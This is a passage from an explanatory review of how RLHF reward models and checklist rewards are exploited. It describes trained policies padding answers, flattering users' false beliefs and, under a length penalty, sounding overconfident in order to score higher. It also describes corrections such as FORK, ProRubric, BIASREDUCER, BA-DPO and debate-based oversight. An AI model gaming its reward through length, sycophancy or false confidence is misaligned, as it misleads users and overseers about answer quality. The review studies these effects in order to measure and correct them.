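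After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on such checklists, its answers to medical questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of presence items it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the weighted share of correctness and absence items it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Three stronger AI models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

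A weak AI rater made the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited items for which all three stronger models rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a two-part item. With a more accurate rater, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The figures on length and preference in the previous two paragraphs come from the training run with the more accurate rater, so more accurate rating does not solve the problem.

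Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence items and length as a correlation, and they did not train a second policy on checklists with more weight on mistakes. The result without the checklist also depends on their instructions, which told the AI models to score an answer listing many items with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. A developer may well want that standard, but they did not have people choose between these answers.

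### Changing how the checklist counts

More weight on mistakes does not seem to be enough. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried this with the same starting model and source of checklists, and also developed a reward called FORK that penalises unnecessary sentences. Each checklist item has one unit of credit, which is divided among all the sentences that address it. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter. An AI rater sets the credit a sentence needs to count as necessary and separately checks whether it is correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and coverage is the ordinary checklist score. In its basic form, the reward is

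reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

An answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.32, although the plain average of the two is 0.50. High coverage therefore can't make up for a lot of padding.

The table shows results for trained models on medical questions. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without the checklist, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

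| Training reward | Average length in characters | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Ordinary checklist | 9,195 | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| More weight on things to avoid | 9,106 | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% |
| FORK | 3,533 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

FORK removed most of the extra length and kept most of the gain in coverage. This is good evidence that the reward caused the padding, because the researchers changed the reward and kept the starting model and questions the same. The preference figures are less reliable, because they changed when Ryu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. FORK's figure rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the figure for another version of their reward rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK also counts a useful sentence as unnecessary if it covers something that isn't on the checklist.

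*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the fault to adding up the items, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras, as in the bicarbonate example. After training on ordinary medical checklists, the policy answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case. Across all cases, its score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed this score, so length alone was not the problem.

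The remedy, ProRubric, divides a checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. Suppose the bicarbonate checklist put the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction and the mistake to avoid in one group, and the remaining items in another. The answer without the safe dose would then earn 51% instead of 81%. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. Models trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, with no loss of coverage. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and an AI rater, not the physicians, applied the criteria.

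The damage also depends on the subject. In the same experiments, two AI raters without a checklist preferred the untrained model on medical questions but almost always preferred the trained one on writing tasks. A user who asks for a story may want a long one, but a long reply to a worried parent can make the advice to call an ambulance easy to miss.

### Experts, time and sources

Expert raters can spot errors that other people miss, but they don't necessarily write better rewards. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, policies trained on checklists written by people scored 34.8% on HealthBench, slightly below the 35.9% for policies trained on checklists that an AI model wrote with a reference answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's own checklists, which physicians wrote, still rewarded the presence of something. That is more balanced than 90.2%,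 but even experts find it easier to list what to include than what to avoid.

A developer can leave out subjects that raters lack the expertise to judge. Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing computer code because their raters were not programmers. This avoids uninformed ratings, but the reward model must then extrapolate if the policy is later trained on code.

More time and better access to sources should reduce mistakes about facts but not a shared taste for long or flattering answers. Neither will prevent every factual mistake. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many faulty programs even though they could test them, and the experts for *GDPval* often disagreed despite spending over an hour on each comparison. Neither project compared the same raters with more and less time, so the results do not show how much extra time helps.

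Giving raters more information works best when it shows them exactly what they could not see. The white lines in OpenAI's 2017 robot experiment did this, and they changed the trained robot's behaviour as well as the ratings.

### Critiques and debate

An AI model can also point out possible errors before a person rates an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

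In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The questions had known answers, so this too is a gain in accuracy.

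Debate may help mainly by giving judges information they lack. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges could not see, but results were mixed on other tasks. None of these three experiments trained an answering model on the assisted judgements, so they show that ratings can improve, but not that training on those ratings produces a less biased model.

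Raters who use AI critiques can agree more often without being more accurate. Two raters who each judge correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, will agree on 58% of pairs. If both simply follow the same AI critique, which is also right 70% of the time, they will agree on every pair. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to check whether critiques help.

### Rating answers to one's own prompts

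Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Someone who states a false belief in a prompt usually holds it, while an independent rater is less likely to share it.

Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 30% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts do the rating, and all of them hold the belief, they choose agreement 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 in its favour. If independent raters do it instead, and only one in five holds the belief, they choose agreement 40% of the time, and the gap is 0.41 in favour of correction. Changing the raters would then reverse which answer the reward model learns to score higher.

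The conjecture matters because votes on Arena and thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT both come from the people who wrote the prompts. But Shapira and colleagues did not test it on ratings or trained models. A good test would randomly assign people to rate answers to their own prompts or to someone else's, then train a policy on each set of ratings. Comparing Arena's voters with hired raters would not be enough, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

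Independent rating might not remove all of the bias. Shapira and colleagues note that raters may prefer a supportive answer out of politeness, even if they don't share the user's belief. Independent raters also know less about what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks for a poem for a colleague's retirement, an independent rater can't tell whether it suits the colleague as the user can.

### Rewards that need no rater

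For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a rater's judgement, by running code against a set of tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution. The check gives the same result whether the answer sounds confident or hesitant, so raters' preferences for tone or flattery cannot affect it.

A check can still reward the wrong thing, but the cause is then the developer's design. Wen and colleagues saw this problem in their trained models when the reward covered only the two easiest tests, and it was much smaller when the reward covered actual correctness.

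Even a perfect automatic check covers only part of what users want. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a model can also reach the right result through faulty reasoning, and recommends using rubrics alongside automatic checks. It describes research in which combining checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Advice on whether to leave a job, for example, can't be checked automatically, because there is nothing to run and no solution to compare it with.

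Combining automated tests with a rater's score does not prevent bias in the part the rater judges. Suppose a model earns one point if its program passes the tests and up to one more for how clearly it explains the program. Once nearly all of its programs pass, differences in reward come almost entirely from the rated explanations, and further training will mostly reinforce whatever the rater likes about them.

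## Can the reward be corrected after the ratings are collected?

Developers can change a reward after the ratings are in, but they cannot work out what to change from the ratings alone. If raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the extra length may have helped them or merely impressed them, and both explanations fit the data equally well. To narrow the gap between what raters chose and what they meant to reward, a developer has to add something from outside the ratings, usually a decision that a certain trait should not count. Without that, a method can at best make the reward model match the raters' choices more closely, including their biases.

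### Subtracting length

Many corrections deal only with length. The simplest is a penalty:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. With this penalty, 500 extra characters lower an answer's score by half a point, which reduces its chance of beating an otherwise equally scored answer from 50% to 38%.

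Developers can estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores instead of setting a penalty per character in advance. They use locally weighted regression to fit a curve showing how the score typically changes with length, then subtract that curve from the reward. This also removes any credit that longer answers had earned by being better.

ODIN, a method from 2024, separates length from content during reward model training. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes it as a reward model with two outputs, one for content and one for style. Developers can then train a policy on the content score alone. Kim, Oh and Lee object that ODIN never varies an answer's length while holding its content fixed, so the content score may still depend partly on length.

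Removing a preference for length can create the opposite preference. Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better answer is more elaborately styled in the easy pairs and plainer in the hard pairs. For the reward model FsfairX, the regression raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

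The researchers also used each corrected reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with its own. The length-controlled win rate in the table estimates how often GPT-4 Turbo would prefer the trained model's answers if both models' answers were equally long.

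| Correction to FsfairX | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Regression | 47.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |

Across two reward models and two trained models, the penalty lowered the ordinary win rate by 3 to 7 points and raised the length-controlled win rate by about as much. Whether the drop in the ordinary win rate matters depends on why GPT-4 Turbo preferred the longer answers. If it has a length bias, the uncorrected model won some comparisons with answers that were longer but no better.

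### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also retrain a reward model on examples that discourage a trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a trait such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the trait to the losing answer. They assumed the original winner would also beat the rewritten loser, so nobody had to judge the new pairs. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data varied.

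On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often reward models and people favoured the version with the trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

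The design of the added pairs probably explains this mixed result. In every added pair, the answer with the trait loses, so the reward model learns to penalize the trait rather than ignore it. This helps when the reward model scores a trait higher than people do. But people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so training against lists moved the reward models away from human judgement. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected rewards.

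Kim and colleagues designed training pairs to separate length from content. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, they rewrite the answers to change their length but not their meaning, and check whether the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they add a training pair in which B beats a version of A cut to B's length. They also add pairs of equally long answers in which the one with worse content loses. They report that this reduced length bias and led to more concise policies.

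The reward model, rather than a rater, labels the shortened pair. Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between equally long answers reflects content. But if B won because it sounded more confident, the new pair would reinforce the preference for confidence.

### Editing the reward model from inside

A trained reward model can also be corrected without further training. It turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of this activity that tracks a trait. For length, they recorded the activity at the end of padded and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. The average difference between the two gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activity h, they then compute the score from

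corrected activity = h − (p · h) × p

Suppose a concise answer measures 2 along p and a padded one measures 5, and each unit adds 0.4 to the score. This difference gives the padded answer 1.2 extra points. After the correction, both answers measure zero along p, which removes those extra points and leaves all other differences between the answers unchanged.

The same procedure can correct a bias in either direction. It reduced the correlation between score and length on a broad benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa reward model, which favoured long answers. Newer reward models penalised padding too heavily, and for these the correction slightly raised the scores of longer answers. It also raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems.

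Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.33. For sycophancy, the researchers could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

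Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, bold text, exclamation marks, paragraph breaks or words repeated from the prompt, and hold each at its median value. In FsfairX, this changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. With the correction, the trained Llama model's ordinary win rate rose to 51.2% and its length-controlled win rate to 39.5%. But the model's answers still averaged 2,345 characters, so the correction may have done little harm partly because it had little effect.

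These methods apply the same correction everywhere, although a reward model may rely on length for one kind of prompt and on confidence for another. BIASREDUCER (Liu et al., 2026) chooses its corrections for each new dataset. It first learns to detect a list of traits in the reward model's activity, using deliberate rewrites and natural differences between answers. For each trait, it then finds an adjustment to the weights that produce the final score. On a new dataset, it ranks the traits by how strongly they affect the scores and applies the most relevant adjustments. This last step requires only the answers and their scores, not raters' choices.

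Across five reward models, BIASREDUCER raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, but it only brought accuracy to about the level of guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original version of one of the reward models and the other using its corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10.

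| Policy and reward | Quality | Average words | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 274 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 331 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected reward | 4.53 | 285 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 301 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 318 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward | 4.01 | 291 | 0.03 |

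The corrected reward prevented most or all of the lengthening without lowering judged quality. However, BIASREDUCER limits the strength of each adjustment so that the reward model still predicts most of the choices in the original preference data. If those choices strongly share a bias, removing it would make the predictions less accurate, so the limit may prevent a full correction. The method is therefore better suited to the learning gap than to the rating gap.

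### Modelling each rater's bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, put rater bias into the model of how people choose. The developer names a trait, and each rater k gets a number θₖ for how much that rater favours it:

log odds that rater k chooses A over B = r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (t(A) − t(B))

Here t is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Training fits the policy and the bias numbers together, but only the policy is used to write answers. The policy learns less from a choice that the rater's bias already explains. When the policy does not yet favour either answer, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.50. Accounting for a rater's bias of 1.0 towards a trait that only one answer has lowers the weight to 0.27 if the rater chose that answer and raises it to 0.73 if they chose the other.

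A developer can estimate from the choices how much raters' biases differ, but not how much bias they share. Suppose one rater chooses a list over a response without one 82% of the time, and another does so 62% of the time. The log odds are 1.5 and 0.5, so the raters' biases differ by 1.0. But the list may be no better than the other response, in which case the biases are 1.5 and 0.5, or it may be better by 0.5, in which case they are 1.0 and zero. Both explanations predict the same choices. The developer therefore has to decide how common a trait such as list formatting should be, either by keeping the starting model's rate or by setting a target.

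To test the method on a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. The starting model used names associated with women about half the time. That share was 96% after ordinary DPO and 54 to 55% after the corrected version. Across both kinds of name and two models, the correction removed 81 to 95% of the shift.

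The correction worked about as well with one bias number for all raters as with a separate number for each, since the policy's input doesn't identify the rater. The separate numbers did accurately identify each rater's leanings. Group-DRO, an existing method that gives more weight to groups for which the model performs poorly, removed only 4 to 18% of the shift, because it targets differences between groups rather than a bias they share.

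With 227 real raters, ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the correction removed about half of this increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of the increase should have been removed. The researchers therefore also checked whether the policy's implicit reward predicted raters' choices more accurately when the two answers differed greatly in length. Its accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher on such pairs after ordinary DPO, but no more than 1.9 points higher after the correction, which suggests that the corrected policy relied much less on length.

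### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising. For each prompt, training subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, exp(β × reward), of the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. "Smallest" here means that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have given.

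In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 0.5 and every correction scored zero, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at 20%. If one in ten agreeing answers is so fawning that it scores −5.29, the penalty is 0.39 at an optimisation strength of β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 4, so a developer who changes β has to recalculate the penalty. All agreeing answers to a prompt lose the same amount, so the reward model's ranking among them stays the same.

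Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty on agreement that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with each of two misconceptions 20% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 1.0 higher than the reward for disagreeing on the first, but the two rewards are equal on the second. At β = 1, a shared penalty of 0.57 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement rises to 28% on the first and falls to 12% on the second.

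The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and developers must also know which beliefs are false. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support it through emphasis or selective framing. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the benefit of their penalty end to end, but they cite earlier research in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. No one has yet tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one.

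### Ensembles and KL limits

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Suppose three reward models all give a good answer a score of 0, but give a nonsensical one scores of 5, −1 and 0. Using the lowest score ranks the nonsensical answer below the good one, despite the first model's error. But if all three models learned from raters who liked padding, and give padded answers bonuses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, even the lowest score includes a bonus of at least 0.5.

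Ensembles therefore help with errors that differ between reward models, which are part of the learning gap. They might also reduce leanings inherited from base models, since Christian and colleagues found that these leanings differ between reward models based on Llama and those based on Gemma. Fein and colleagues add that an ensemble cannot target one specific spurious feature for removal.

A KL limit restricts how far the policy can move, but not which traits change. If nothing else about the answers changes, raising agreement from 20% to 97% takes a KL divergence of only about 1.4. A limit of 0.02 would keep agreement below 30%, but it would also allow only 11% of the maximum gain in gold reward in the earlier best-of-N example. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with real raters, ordinary DPO and the corrected version ended up equally far from the starting model, although one lengthened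 its answers about twice as much as the other. KL limits can also fail in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues described.

### Which gap each correction can narrow

Ensembles and KL limits address only the learning gap, because they add no information about which of the raters' preferences are mistaken. The methods in the table can help against rater bias too, because someone names a trait to discount. They discount that trait whether the raters favoured it or the reward model picked it up by accident. But they also let a developer override a reasonable preference.

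| Correction | Gap it can narrow | Measured effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Both, for length only | Ordinary win rate fell 3 to 7 points; length-controlled win rate rose |
| Counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Both | RewardBench scores almost unchanged; no policy trained |
| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | Both | RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% for length and stayed at 70.1% for hedging |
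| BIASREDUCER | Mainly the learning gap | Judged quality similar or higher |
| Rater bias terms (Ferrara and colleagues) | Mainly the rating gap | No clear loss, but the judge of the length experiment may favour long answers |
| Agreement penalty (Shapira and colleagues) | Both, for agreement only | Not measured |

The small losses on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are only weak reassurance. Both benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

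### How a length penalty caused overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues showed what such benchmarks can miss. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, with a Skywork reward model that has 8 billion. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each penalty level with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
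|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked.

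Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another trait that the reward favours. In their account, once a policy can no longer gain reward by writing more, it gains reward by sounding more certain.

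The length penalty made the model less reliable, but the experiment leaves some doubt about this explanation of why. Hedging phrases take up tokens, so the penalty would discourage them even if the reward model did not favor confident answers. Shorter answers may also leave less room for working out a fact, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy. Repeating the training with a reward model that has no preference for confidence would help separate these explanations.

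Ferrara and colleagues also report that R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length correction, cut a model's answers to 138 tokens with the correction at its published strength. But 70% of those answers contained formatting such as headings or bold text, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

A length penalty might also favour sycophantic answers, because these can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be at fault. After accounting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were on average about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. However, sycophancy did not clearly rise in the training experiment.

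### Why tests on fixed answers miss the change

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by the policy it produces. The correction succeeds if the intended quality rises and no other spurious trait changes. If quality falls and no other spurious trait changes, the developer has overcorrected. If another spurious trait changes and quality doesn't rise, the correction has replaced one bias with another. Quality can also rise while another bias grows, which a developer could easily mistake for complete success.

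A test on fixed answers shows how the corrected reward scores those answers, but the outcome of training also depends on what the starting model tends to write. Suppose a correction adds a point to short answers, and the reward is otherwise the same for every answer. Two starting models each write short answers half the time and hedge in 40% of all answers. The first hedges equally often in short and long answers, while the second hedges in 10% of its short answers and 70% of its long ones.

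After training at β = 1, both models write short answers 73% of the time. The first still hedges in 40% of its answers, but the second now hedges in 26%. Both were trained with the same reward model, which gives the same scores on any fixed test set, so no such test could have predicted the difference.

The general proof by Lamparth and colleagues is similar. It uses four starting models, and the same correction has a different result for each one: success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection. Every score computed on the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows each answer's true quality.

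The outcomes differ in how the trained model's quality and spurious traits change, so tests on the model's own answers can distinguish them. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compares the two policies on both measures. Best-of-N selection can substitute for full training and takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families and reporting correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

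### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough evidence to certify success. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own tests. Twelve improved the quality of trained or selected answers, but their papers reported too little about other traits. The remaining 13 were not tested for their effect on the quality of such answers.

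One of the two retested methods was the regression that subtracts length. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before. In one case, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

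The other was the method by Fein and colleagues, which improved quality for four of five reward models but not the fifth. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they counted their own method among the five methods that sometimes lowered quality.

Developers who test the trained policy can rule out substitution only among the traits they measure. When Ferrara and colleagues planted two biases and corrected for only one, the other remained in the policy. The main comparison of policies trained with BIASREDUCER covers quality, wordiness and sycophancy, but not stated confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.
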